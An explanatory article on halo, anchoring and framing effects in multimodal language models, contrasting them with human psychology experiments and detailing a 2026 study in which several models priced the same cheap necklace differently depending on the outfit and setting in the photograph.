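# Halo effects and context-driven valuation bias in multimodal language models

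## What a halo effect is, and when context is legitimate evidence

A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images as well as text, can price the same necklace very differently depending on the photograph. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) showed several models a gold-tone chain that had cost $2.43 online. One of them, Kimi K3, priced it on average at $103.90 when someone wore it with a tailored blazer in front of a wood-panelled wall, and at $45.50 when it lay flat with nobody in the picture.

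A halo effect occurs when an impression formed from one attribute spreads to judgements of other, unrelated attributes. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, in a study of how army officers rated their men. In the necklace case, the blazer and the panelling would create the impression, which would then affect the estimate of the chain's price. But a person's clothes are also some evidence about the kind of jewellery they wear, and an appraiser who ignored them might do worse. Most of the difficulty in this subject lies in distinguishing a halo effect from legitimate use of this evidence.

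A *valuation* is any number a model gives for what an item is worth (a price, a salary) or how good it is (a score). A *context cue* is anything in the image or prompt other than the item itself, such as clothing, background, a name or a number printed nearby. The *neutral condition*, here the flat photograph, shows the same item without the cue under test. The *context ratio* is a model's average price in one context divided by its average price in the neutral condition, about 2.3 in this example.

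### From a photograph to a number

A VLM, also called a multimodal large language model, has no access to a price list unless someone connects it to one. Developers usually build a VLM by joining a vision encoder to a language model and then training the combined model on instructions and conversations, as *DamageArbiter* (2026) describes. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. In LLaVA, a widely copied open design, another step converts these lists into the numerical format the language model uses for words, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026). The language model then processes the chain, the blazer, the wall and the typed question as one sequence.

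The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word, or a piece of a word or number). Software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the price is written out. This procedure does not separate the item from its background. If the panelling doesn't affect the model's price for the chain, that is because of what the model learned in training. An irrelevant cue can therefore change the answer by shifting the probabilities. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) examines this effect for numbers placed in a prompt.

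The software normally draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same photograph and question can yield $85 in one *session* (a fresh conversation that gives one independent estimate) and $120 in the next. Lee left this randomness at each provider's default, ran about ten sessions per model and photograph, and took the geometric mean, which a single very high price distorts less than it does the ordinary average. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) instead used a temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, of zero and a fixed random seed to make its results repeatable. This removes the scatter but not any bias, so a biased model returns the same shifted number each time.

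### Where people use the numbers

Ordinary users are most likely to encounter a machine valuation when selling something second-hand. eBay offers a tool that analyses a seller's photo and fills in the title, description, category and a suggested price. Meta (2026) added a similar feature to Facebook Marketplace, where people in the US and Canada post more than 3.5 million listings a day. Its suggested price draws on similar items listed in the area, so it need not depend on the photo alone. In the consumer column *Your phone is a free appraiser*, Komando (2026) told readers to photograph things from the attic, let AI identify and price them, and then check eBay's sold listings. Details of nearby objects can end up in these AI-generated listings. Value Added Resource's *Meta Launches AI Listing Tools for Facebook Marketplace* describes a test of Meta's tool on a mug, in which the generated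 text included details of a coaster. The blogger blamed the photo rather than the AI.

Geerts and colleagues gave three language models, all now old or small, written details of homes in King County (the Seattle area), Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. The models' estimates approached the accuracy of conventional machine-learning models but didn't exceed it. *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (2026) compared multimodal models' ratings of building condition, from 1 to 5, with human ratings for 1,281 street-view photographs.

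It is less clear how much insurers use VLMs to estimate dollar amounts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists estimating repair costs and assessing damage from photos among the uses of AI in claims. In the association's surveys, 88% of 193 car insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers used AI or machine learning, planned to, or planned to explore it. But those figures cover every kind of machine learning, and VLMs that estimate dollar amounts may be a small part of it. In The News-Press' *Home insurers use of AI raises concern for policyholders* (2026), a spokesperson for Verisk, the company behind the claims program Xactimate, said that the program "does not generate repair costs using AI". *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) outlines a system in which the vision model assesses the damage and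 the insurer's own calculations convert that assessment into a payment.

When an agent does the shopping, a person has fewer chances to catch a bad price. Under the payment scheme in Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), a user names brands, products and a spending limit, and the agent buys once an offer meets them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week trial with 69 employees, Claude agents bargained over the employees' real belongings and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone to sign off. In parallel runs, the same broken folding bike went for $65 when a stronger model sold it and $38 when a weaker one did. The difference came from the model rather than a context cue, but participants with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. A halo effect in such a market would presumably be just as hard to notice.

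Some valuations are grades, as when developers use language models to judge other models' output. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), these grades affect training data, content moderation, and whether a draft is revised again.

*Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?* (2026), a study of low-priced art, warns that machine-generated prices are not appraisals and should not guide purchases.

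### Halo, anchoring, framing and baseline error

The price of the necklace can go wrong in four ways that are easy to lump together.

In a halo effect, changing the setting changes the price a model gives, even though the chain and the question stay the same. A scruffy setting can also lower the price below the one the model gives in a neutral setting.

Now suppose the wall behind the wearer shows the room number 400. If the price estimate rises towards 400, that is *anchoring*, the pull of a number seen beforehand on a later estimate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 description of estimates "biased toward the initially presented values". The cue here is itself a number, and its size determines whether the estimate rises or falls, so a room number of 4 would pull the price down however smart the blazer was.

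A *framing effect* occurs when describing the same facts differently changes a judgment, even with no new object in the picture. For example, the price may differ depending on whether the seller writes that 90% of the gold plating is intact or that 10% has worn away. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses a version of this with an exact answer. A population is 60% group A and 40% group B. One prompt gives each group's success rate, the other gives each group's failure rate, and both ask for the overall chance of success. The right answer is the same for both prompts, so a model that gives two different answers is wrong on at least one.

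*Baseline error* is the gap between the estimate and the true price in the neutral condition. Kimi's estimate of $45.50 for the chain lying flat is 18.7 times the receipt price of $2.43. With the context ratio of 2.28, the estimate for the formal photograph is nearly 43 times the receipt price, but the baseline error contributes far more to that figure than the blazer does. Which price counts as true is also debatable, because Lee puts a plausible retail price for such a chain at $15 to $40, and no photograph could show that someone had bought it for $2.43.

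Baseline error can occur without context effects, and vice versa. A model that prices everything at ten times its worth in every setting has an enormous baseline error but no halo effect. Another model's prices could be right on average and still change with irrelevant background details, such as the wallpaper.

### When the setting is evidence

Imagine an appraiser who has only a photograph to go on, and who thinks the necklace is either costume jewellery worth $25 or fine jewellery worth $400. If *p* is the chance that it is fine, the expected price is

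25 × (1 − *p*) + 400 × *p* = 25 + 375*p* dollars.

In a plain photo the appraiser puts *p* at 10%, which gives a price of $62.50. In a formal photo the appraiser puts it at 30%, on the grounds that people in tailored blazers own more fine jewellery, and the price rises to $137.50. This reasoning is sound, and it produces a ratio of 2.2, very close to Kimi's 2.28. The probabilities are invented, so the example doesn't show that Kimi's valuations are justified, but it does show that a ratio of that size can't by itself establish a bias.

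A context cue is *diagnostic* if it carries real information about an item's value, so that a careful appraiser should use it, and *irrelevant* if it carries none. Houses have many diagnostic cues, partly because a buyer gets the street along with the building. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Real Estate Appraisal* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies that value homes using photographs of kitchens and bathrooms, street views and even the view from the window. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) reviews earlier work that found such images add information that other data lack. Similarly, a photo of a decaying roof gives an insurer good reason to expect more damage from hail.

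The panelling behind the necklace is a weaker case because it isn't included in the sale. At best it is indirect evidence of what sort of necklace this is, and the strength of that evidence depends on how sellers' photographs are made. eBay has a tool that replaces the background of a seller's photo with a themed scene, such as a sleek tabletop or the rugged outdoors. When any seller can use any backdrop, the backdrop is almost no evidence about the goods.

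A shift in price is an error if the appraiser already knows the item's identity and material. If the prompt gives the maker, the model and the metal, and these settle that the chain is costume jewellery, then *p* is zero in both photographs, both prices should be $25, and the warranted ratio is exactly 1. If the appraiser is less than certain, the setting should matter less as their prior confidence increases. Had the chance of fine jewellery been 1% in the plain photo, evidence of the same strength as before would raise it only to 3.75%, and the price from $28.75 to about $39, a ratio of 1.36. Confidence seems to govern models' reactions too, though not always for the better. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while unconfident models remained susceptible even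 when they were accurate.

A shift is also an error if the appraiser knows that the cue is arbitrary. A researcher who puts the same chain into both photographs knows that the blazer carries no information about it. A model given only one of the photographs in a fresh session lacks this information, so the two-type reasoning is still available to it. Careful experiments therefore state in the prompt that the cue is arbitrary. Jhang gave models the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source, and in another task compared a randomly set default with the recommendation of an adviser who had studied the case. A sensible estimator gives no weight to the random number or the random default, but may well move toward the source's figure and the adviser's recommendation. However, Jhang's "reliable" figures were all off by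 a factor of 1.5, and a model that already has the true answer may reasonably ignore them.

Finally, a cue may be informative but shift the valuation more than its information justifies. This is the hardest condition to establish because it requires data about the world as well as the model. In the worked example, the chance of fine jewellery rises from 10% to 30%, which means going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 7, a factor of about 3.9. By Bayes' rule, this is justified only if the ratio of formal to plain settings is about 3.9 times as high in photographs of fine necklaces as in photographs of costume ones. If counting photographs gave a factor of 1.5 instead, the chance should rise only to about 14%, the price to about $79 and the context ratio to 1.26, so a ratio of 2.2 would be a large overreaction. Conversely, an appraiser who gave $62.50 for both photographs would be ignoring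 evidence, so a remedy that drives every context ratio to 1 can make valuations worse.

The calculation assumes that the appraiser reports an expected price. An appraiser who instead reports the price of the likelier type would answer $25 both times, because costume jewellery is still more likely when the other type has a 30% chance. A request for "the price" does not specify whether the model should give the expected price or the price of the likelier type.

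## What experiments on people found

Most tests for halo, anchoring and framing in models copy experiments that psychologists and economists first ran on people. Some of those experiments have produced much more reliable results than others. In the experiment that most resembles valuation by a model, people bid for goods after seeing an arbitrary number, but its results are among the least reliable.

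### Impressions of people

Thorndike based his case for the halo effect on correlations between ratings. In his 1920 study, officers rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and he checked how closely the ratings moved together (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). For three of the raters, physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character, which Thorndike called "too high and too even". The early textbook *Procedures in Employment Psychology* gives another of his figures, an average correlation of .67 between airmen's ratings as officers and as flyers. But Thorndike had no independent measure of the men's qualities, so he relied on his own sense of how closely such qualities go together when he called the correlations too high.

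Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972), in *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, controlled the first impression instead, by giving 60 students, half of them women, photographs of an attractive, an average and an unattractive person. The students rated each person on 27 personality traits and predicted how their marriages and careers would go. The students expected the attractive people to have more desirable personalities, happier marriages and more prestigious jobs, but not to be better parents. Later studies found the same general pattern, with an average effect of about half a standard deviation.

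These students had only a face to judge from, so they were guessing at qualities they couldn't see. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, regarded this as the weak version of the phenomenon, since people may believe that nice people have nice attributes and deduce the rest. In the strong version, a general impression changes how people judge something they can see or hear perfectly well, which is much harder to defend as an inference.

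Nisbett and Wilson tested the strong version by filming two interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who spoke English with a marked accent. He was warm and respectful towards students in one interview, but in the other he was cold and explained that he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version, which lasted about seven minutes. They rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, and the average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing, while the overwhelming majority of the second found it irritating.

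The lecturer may have smiled more in the friendly interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between versions. This check covers his face and gestures but not his accent, which he might have softened when he was being friendly. The questionnaire also asked how students would feel about each characteristic if they took his course, and an accent may really be more irritating when it belongs to someone you would dread listening to for a term.

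The raters were largely unaware of the effect. The experimenters asked 34 of them whether liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of those traits. One student said, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) later warned raters about the halo effect in advance and found that the warning did not prevent it. A rater's explanation for a score is thus poor evidence of what produced it, at least in people.

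Landy and Sigall (1974) came closer to valuation, because their raters judged a piece of work. Sixty male students graded a good or a poor essay on a nine-point scale, with a photograph of an attractive woman attached as the author, a photograph of an unattractive one, or no photograph. The good essay averaged 6.7 with the attractive photograph, 5.9 with the unattractive one and 6.6 with none, and the poor essay averaged 5.2, 2.7 and 4.7. Comparing the poor essay's scores with the no-photograph condition splits the 2.5-point gap between the two photographs into half a point added by the attractive one and two points taken away by the unattractive one.

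Beliefs about character also seem to affect judgments of looks. *What Is Good Is Beautiful (and What Isn't, Isn't)* (He et al., 2022) found that information about people's moral character changed how attractive others judged their faces to be.

### When good qualities really do go together

Thorndike's ratings alone do not reveal how much of the correlation between qualities the raters added, a problem that the later experiments mostly avoid. Fit officers may actually lead better, in which case even an accurate rater's scores for fitness and leadership will correlate. *Ubiquitous Halo* (Cooper, 1981), a review, distinguishes *true halo*, the correlation among the qualities themselves, from *illusory halo*, the correlation that the rater adds.

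A simple model makes the difficulty plain. Suppose each score is the person's true level on that quality, plus the rater's general impression of the person, plus noise, and suppose these three parts are independent of one another. The correlation between the scores on two qualities is then

(*c* + *h*) / (*v* + *h* + *n*),

where *v* is the variance of each true quality, *c* the covariance between the two, *h* the variance of the general impression and *n* the variance of the noise. Set *v* to 1, so that *c* is also the true correlation. With a true correlation of .1, a halo of .4 and noise of .5, the scores correlate at .5/1.9, or about .26. With a true correlation of .5, no halo at all and noise of .9, they also correlate at .5/1.9. A researcher who has only the scores can't tell these two raters apart.

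Nisbett and Wilson also suggested that differences in taste could create the correlation. A football player, for example, may like hearty men and find brawny men handsome. If hearty men also tend to be brawny, his ratings of likability and looks will correlate even though neither judgement has influenced the other.

Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, noted that several studies had found *less* correlation in the ratings than in the qualities themselves. The same formula shows how this can happen even when raters are subject to halo. With a true correlation of .6, a halo of .2 and noise of 1, the scores correlate at only .36, because the noise lowers the correlation more than the halo raises it.

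Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes that differed widely in the real correlations among the rated qualities. The real correlations had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and only extreme differences had a reliable effect. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the Relationship Between True Halo and Halo Error in Performance Ratings*, found no relationship between the true correlations and the size of the raters' error. The raters therefore probably contributed a good deal to the correlations that Thorndike saw, but neither study provides a way to measure the amount of halo from a table of scores.

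One proposed statistical correction for halo was to remove the influence of each rater's overall evaluation from the separate scores. Murphy (1982), in *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo*, objected that this inevitably removes some real differences between people too, since someone who is good at most parts of a job deserves a high overall evaluation. In 1993, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt called for a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*.

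An experiment can avoid Cooper's objection by changing the impression while keeping the object fixed, as Nisbett and Wilson did with one lecturer and Landy and Sigall did with one essay. This is easy to do with a model. The objection still applies fully to studies that infer halo from correlations among a model's scores for different criteria.

### Arbitrary numbers and what people will pay

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

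Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested the same method on consumer products. They showed 55 MBA students two computer accessories, two wines, a design book and a box of chocolates, with an average shop price of about $70. Students first said whether they would buy each item for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then gave their *willingness to pay*, meaning the most they would give for it. For some of these answers, the experimenters would draw a random price, and a student whose stated maximum was higher would actually buy the item at that price. Under this rule, students did best to state their true maximum, because overstating it risked paying more than the item was worth to them and understating it risked missing a bargain.

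Students with social security numbers above the median stated values 57% to 107% higher than the rest, depending on the product. Students in the top fifth of numbers typically bid about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the cordless keyboard above the cheaper trackball. They seemed to know which item was worth more but not how much either was worth, a pattern called "coherent arbitrariness".

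In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues played 132 people an unpleasant noise and asked how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. People who had first considered a hypothetical offer of 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents after an offer of 10 cents and 43.9 cents in a neutral condition with no prior offer. Most of the difference between the 50-cent and 10-cent groups therefore came from the high anchor.

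The effect on goods was fragile. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure with UCLA students, using a computer-generated random number. They ran one experiment on buying prices and two on selling prices, and in one of the selling experiments they left out the usual explanation of why honest answers were in participants' interest. All three experiments included a cordless keyboard, which allows a direct comparison.

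| Experiment | People analysed | Mean price, lowest fifth of anchors | Mean price, highest fifth of anchors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying | 55 | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | 78 | $30.70 | $28.31 | 0.9 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | 79 | $38.85 | $47.28 | 1.2 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling, no explanation | 79 | $39.69 | $41.62 | 1.0 |

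Results for the other products were much the same, except for a financial calculator, whose ratio was about three in one selling experiment and below one in the buying experiment. For simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, 108 people showed no detectable anchoring.

Fudenberg and colleagues still concluded that anchoring on goods was real but small, partly because all six ratios in their first selling experiment were above one. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of the 79 people priced all six goods after seeing the same number each time. A few people who saw high numbers and tended to ask high prices could have raised several ratios at once. In the buying experiment, five of the six ratios were below one.

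The two teams used different goods, different students and different sources for the number, any of which might explain why their results differed so much. Fudenberg and colleagues cite work by Chapman and Johnson in which a third of participants said that an anchor based on their social security number was informative, and in another experiment 57% thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them. Such people are responding to what they take for a hint, and a randomly generated number gives them less reason to suspect one. The MBA students may have responded this way, but that is only a guess. Simonson and Drolet (2004) also used social security numbers, and found a moderate effect on buying prices and none on selling prices.

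Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment, and the effect came out smaller and not statistically significant. They also explained why a striking first result deserves caution. If π is the prior probability that an effect exists, 1 − β the chance that a study detects it when it does, and α the chance of a false alarm, then the probability that a significant finding is true is

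(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)].

If an effect has a 10% prior probability of being real, and a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% false-alarm rate (all figures invented for illustration), one significant result raises that probability to 64%. A second, independent study would raise it to about 97% if it also found the effect and lower it to about 27% if it didn't.

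Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) then ran a much larger test. They asked 316 people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a transparently random price, then asked for the lowest price they would accept. The random price had no detectable effect. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled experiments on buying and selling prices and did find a moderate effect on average. The results varied a lot between experiments, so the average is not much use for predicting how a particular number will affect the price of a particular product.

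In all of these experiments people had to consider the number as a price before giving their own. Other studies only placed a number nearby, which is closer to how numbers appear in a photo. Nunes and Boatwright (2004) had a vendor sell CDs on a seaside boardwalk in Florida while the next stall displayed a sweatshirt at either $10 or $80. Shoppers were willing to pay an average of about $7.30 for a CD when the sweatshirt was $10 and about $9 when it was $80. They could have taken the sweatshirt's price as a clue to how expensive the boardwalk was. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) tested a number that gives no such clue, the one in a restaurant's name. They reported that people expected to spend more at Studio 97 than at Studio 17, but Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) could not reproduce the effect.

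### Labels and side-by-side comparison

Levin and Gaeth (1988) described the same ground beef to some consumers as 75% lean and to others as 25% fat. People who saw the "lean" label rated the meat as better tasting, less greasy and higher in quality. The gap narrowed when people also tasted the meat, which is roughly what one would expect if the label mattered most to those with little other information.

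The two labels are logically equivalent, but responding to them differently isn't necessarily an error. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions carries information. For instance, people tend to call a glass half empty when it used to be full, and listeners pick up on this. A shopper might reasonably suspect that beef sold as "75% lean" is lean by local standards.

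The other goods on view can affect what people will pay as much as the description does. Hsee (1998) asked people what they would pay for ice cream from a street vendor. One serving was 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and the other was 7 ounces heaped over the top of a 5-ounce cup. People who saw only one serving offered an average of $1.66 for the larger and $2.26 for the smaller. People who saw both offered more for the larger serving, $1.85 against $1.56. Hsee found a similar reversal with crockery. People who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces offered about $33, while people who saw only a set with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones offered about $23.

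The usual explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. People can't easily tell whether eight ounces of ice cream is a lot, but they can see whether a cup is full. Ariely and colleagues mention a political example from Hsee and others. When people judged two candidates separately, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district did better than one who would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. When people compared the two side by side, they preferred the candidate who would bring 5,000 jobs.

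Whether two items appear in the same session therefore matters when testing a model. A model that prices both servings in one conversation is in Hsee's joint condition. It may rank them sensibly there but reverse their order when it prices each in a separate session.

### People as a yardstick for models

Anchoring of factual estimates is the best established of these effects. Klein and colleagues (2014) tested it in 36 samples and found it even stronger than in the original work. Hsee's result also looks solid, since a similar project reproduced another of his examples, in which a $45 scarf seems a more generous gift than a $55 coat, at roughly its original size. Attribute framing and the attractiveness stereotype have appeared in many studies, though in both cases people may be making reasonable inferences. The experiments supporting the strong form of halo are good, but few and small.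 Researchers still dispute whether an arbitrary number changes the price people put on ordinary goods, and the evidence is weaker still for numbers that merely appear in the surroundings.

Comparing a model's result with a single human result from the literature is risky because human results differ so much between studies. If a model's prices for a keyboard differed by a factor of 1.5 between high and low anchors, the model would look much steadier than Ariely and colleagues' students but more easily swayed than Fudenberg and colleagues' students.

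The versions of these experiments written for models also change the task. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* reports signs of all 30 biases it covers in at least some of 20 models, using pairs of prompts modelled on the psychological literature. In the anchoring pair, a manager has to choose what percentage of a resource to allocate, and one version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. The number comes from the questioner rather than from a wheel of fortune, so it could pass for a suggestion. Some people would presumably take it as one, but how many is unknown without giving people the same prompt.

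Standardised effect sizes are also misleading for comparing people with models, because they divide the shift by the spread of the answers. People's answers vary because their tastes and budgets differ, whereas one model's answers vary between sessions only because of random sampling. A $10 shift is an effect size of 0.5 if the standard deviation is $20, but 5 if it is $2. Comparing shifts in dollars or as ratios avoids this problem.

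The famous examples may also have been in a model's training data, so it could recognise the lean beef or wheel of fortune problem without being less swayed by context in general. New pictures and wording reduce that risk, but they have no published human figures, so the researcher has to recruit people to judge the same material, as some of the model studies do. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whether a model is more or less swayed than people are, but not whether either is right, since people can share a bias. Landy and Sigall's students, for example, agreed quite well that the plain woman's essay was worse.

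## One necklace priced in different settings

Nisbett and Wilson kept the lecturer the same and changed his manner. In a similar study of VLMs, published in October 2026, Lee, an independent researcher, kept a cheap necklace the same and changed the scene around it. This is the most direct test of whether a setting changes the price a model gives, but it is small, and some of its results are much firmer than others.

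### Four photographs of the same chain

Lee bought the chain for $2.43 and a matching pair of earrings for $0.71, both from the online marketplace Temu, and wore them in three of the four photographs. The formal photograph has the tailored blazer and the wood-panelled wall, and the party photograph has club lighting. The third shows Lee in a recycling yard, wearing a backwards cap and an open flannel shirt over a tie-dye one. The fourth, the flat-lay, shows only the jewellery.

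Each session began with one photograph and the words "Look at the jewelry in this photo". The model was then asked for the necklace's price, a price range, the material, its confidence and its reasoning. The prompt did not mention clothes or background, and nothing in it indicated that other photographs of the same necklace existed.

The sessions took place on 25 and 26 July 2026, about ten for each model and photograph. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-4o, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3 received photographs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro received only written descriptions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused most requests with an image, giving no price for 87 of 110, but it priced 29 of 30 written descriptions. The other models never refused. The photograph results therefore leave out GPT-4o and cover the other four models. Lee also ran a Gemini model but discarded its results. The log recorded 649 anomalous trials,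 and a defect in the collection software makes it look for Gemini's answers in the wrong place.

Some sessions ended without a usable price even when the model did not refuse. GPT-5.6 gave only seven usable prices for the formal photograph, and Lee warns that the missing answers are not a random subset.

### How the price moved

The table gives the ratios between each model's geometric mean prices, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. These intervals come from redrawing the sessions at random many times and recalculating the ratio each time.

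| Model | Formal ÷ flat-lay | Yard ÷ flat-lay | Formal ÷ yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.30 (2.90–3.78) | 0.99 (0.90–1.09) | 3.32 (2.91–3.83) |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.96 (1.69–2.30) | 1.47 (1.31–1.70) | 1.33 (1.09–1.61) |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.87 (1.45–2.42) | 1.52 (1.15–2.09) | 1.23 (0.82–1.78) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.28 (1.55–3.29) | 0.64 (0.54–0.76) | 3.57 (2.37–5.28) |

All four models priced the chain higher in the formal photograph than in the flat-lay, by a factor of 1.87 to 3.30. The table contains twelve comparisons, and Lee did not correct for their number, so one or two could be false positives. But the evidence that this formal photograph raises the price is good, because the p-value is below .001 for Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok. For Kimi it is .004, right at the threshold under a standard correction for twelve comparisons.

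Claude and Kimi both seem to respond to status. Each priced the chain more than three times higher in the formal photograph than in the yard. The models look almost identical on those two prices alone, but their flat-lay prices show a difference. Claude gave the same price in the yard as in the flat-lay, so its whole gap came from a higher price in the formal scene. Compared with its flat-lay price, Kimi's price was higher in the formal scene and 36% lower in the yard.

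GPT-5.6's prices don't fit a status explanation. Its highest price was $128.50, for the party photograph, more than twice its price for the formal one and about four times its price for the flat-lay. Perhaps club lighting makes gold-tone metal look better, or people wear their better jewellery to parties, but we can't tell from only one party photograph.

Grok priced the necklace higher whenever someone was wearing it, and the difference between its formal and yard prices could easily be due to chance. Lee concludes that for Grok the presence of a person matters more than the clothes. That is plausible, but a worn necklace also shows how big the chain is, which a flat-lay may not. An appraiser could reasonably use that information. However, the yard photograph also showed Claude and Kimi the size of the chain, and their prices did not rise.

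### Where the 43-fold figure came from

In earlier public writing, Lee had circulated a figure of "43×" for the effect of the outfit. It came from dividing Kimi's price for the formal photograph by the receipt price. The paper splits that number into Kimi's baseline error and its context ratio:

103.90 / 2.43 = (45.50 / 2.43) × (103.90 / 45.50)

42.8 ≈ 18.7 × 2.28

The two factors multiply, so the fairest way to compare them is on a log scale, where the baseline error accounts for 78% of the total.

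The other three models show even more clearly why the receipt multiple is misleading. Their flat-lay prices were 7.8 times the receipt price for Claude, 12.8 times for GPT-5.6 and 13.6 times for Grok. Multiplying each figure by the model's context ratio gives a receipt multiple between 25 and 26 for all three. Claude's context ratio is 3.30 and the other two are below 2, so the formal scene affected Claude more, but the receipt multiple alone would suggest that it affected all three equally.

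The baseline error also depends heavily on which price one takes as true. All of the flat-lay prices from Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok fell within Lee's plausible retail range of $15 to $40, as did 10% of Kimi's. If the true price is $24.50, the geometric midpoint of that range, Kimi's formal price is about 4.2 times too high instead of 43 times. This error is the product of a baseline error of 1.86 and the same context ratio of 2.28. The context ratio doesn't change because the true price cancels out, which is the main argument for comparing each model with its own neutral condition.

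### A written description is enough

In the text-only arm, Lee replaced the photographs with descriptions of the same clothes and settings. All six models priced the necklace at least twice as high with the formal description as with the yard description.

| Model | Formal description | Yard description | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $46.30 | $19.00 | 2.44 (2.17–2.78) |
| GPT-5.6 | $122.90 | $31.90 | 3.86 (3.12–4.68) |
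| GPT-4o | $97.00 | $25.00 | 3.89 (2.84–5.31) |
| Grok 4.5 | $62.80 | $24.40 | 2.57 (2.16–3.10) |
| Kimi K3 | $84.00 | $30.10 | 2.79 (2.19–3.53) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $39.70 | $17.80 | 2.24 (1.73–3.04) |

These results are more uniform than the photographic ones. Grok showed no clear difference between the formal and yard photographs, but its ratio here is 2.57. Lee infers that the effect comes at least partly from an association between status words and high prices in the language model, not the vision encoder.

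The two descriptions differ in more than the setting. The formal one mentions drop earrings and the yard one mentions hoop earrings, although the real earrings were the same pair throughout. Drop earrings sound dressier, so that word alone might have raised the necklace's price. It would be surprising if one word explained a twofold or larger price difference in six different models, but measuring its effect would require a rerun with matching earrings. Lee also had no neutral description, so the text arm can't show whether the formal setting raised the price or the yard lowered it.

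Text can also be expected to produce large ratios because a description that calls the chain "gold-tone" gives the model little information besides the blazer and the wall, while a photograph shows the chain's finish and the quality of its links. A careful appraiser with so little information would also rely more on the setting. The text ratio was larger than the photographic one for GPT-5.6 and Grok, but smaller for Claude and Kimi.

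Lee further argues that cropping the photograph or masking the person would not help, because the association is in the language. But this doesn't follow. The language model can react to a blazer in a photograph only if the encoder passes on information about it, so cropping out the blazer removes the cue wherever the association is. The study's software includes a condition with cropped photographs, but Lee never ran it.

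### Telling the model to ignore the setting

In another set of sessions, Lee began the prompt by telling the models to disregard clothing and setting. If the instruction had worked completely, the ratio of formal to yard prices would have dropped to 1. Claude's ratio fell by about a quarter, from 3.32 to 2.58, the only change that could be distinguished from chance. Kimi's fell from 3.57 to 3.02 and Grok's from 1.23 to 0.94, but both results are uncertain enough to be consistent with anything from a halving to a rise of about a third. GPT-5.6's ratio rose from 1.33 to 1.52, which could also be due to chance because only five of its sessions with the formal photograph gave a usable price.

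Claude's remaining ratio of 2.58 is some of the best evidence in the study that the shift is an error, because the user asked for a price that ignores the clothes. A price that still depends on the blazer doesn't meet that request, even if the blazer is good evidence. In the basic sessions, one can defend a higher price for the formal photograph with the reasoning of the two-type appraiser from the first section, but the request to ignore the clothes rules that reasoning out.

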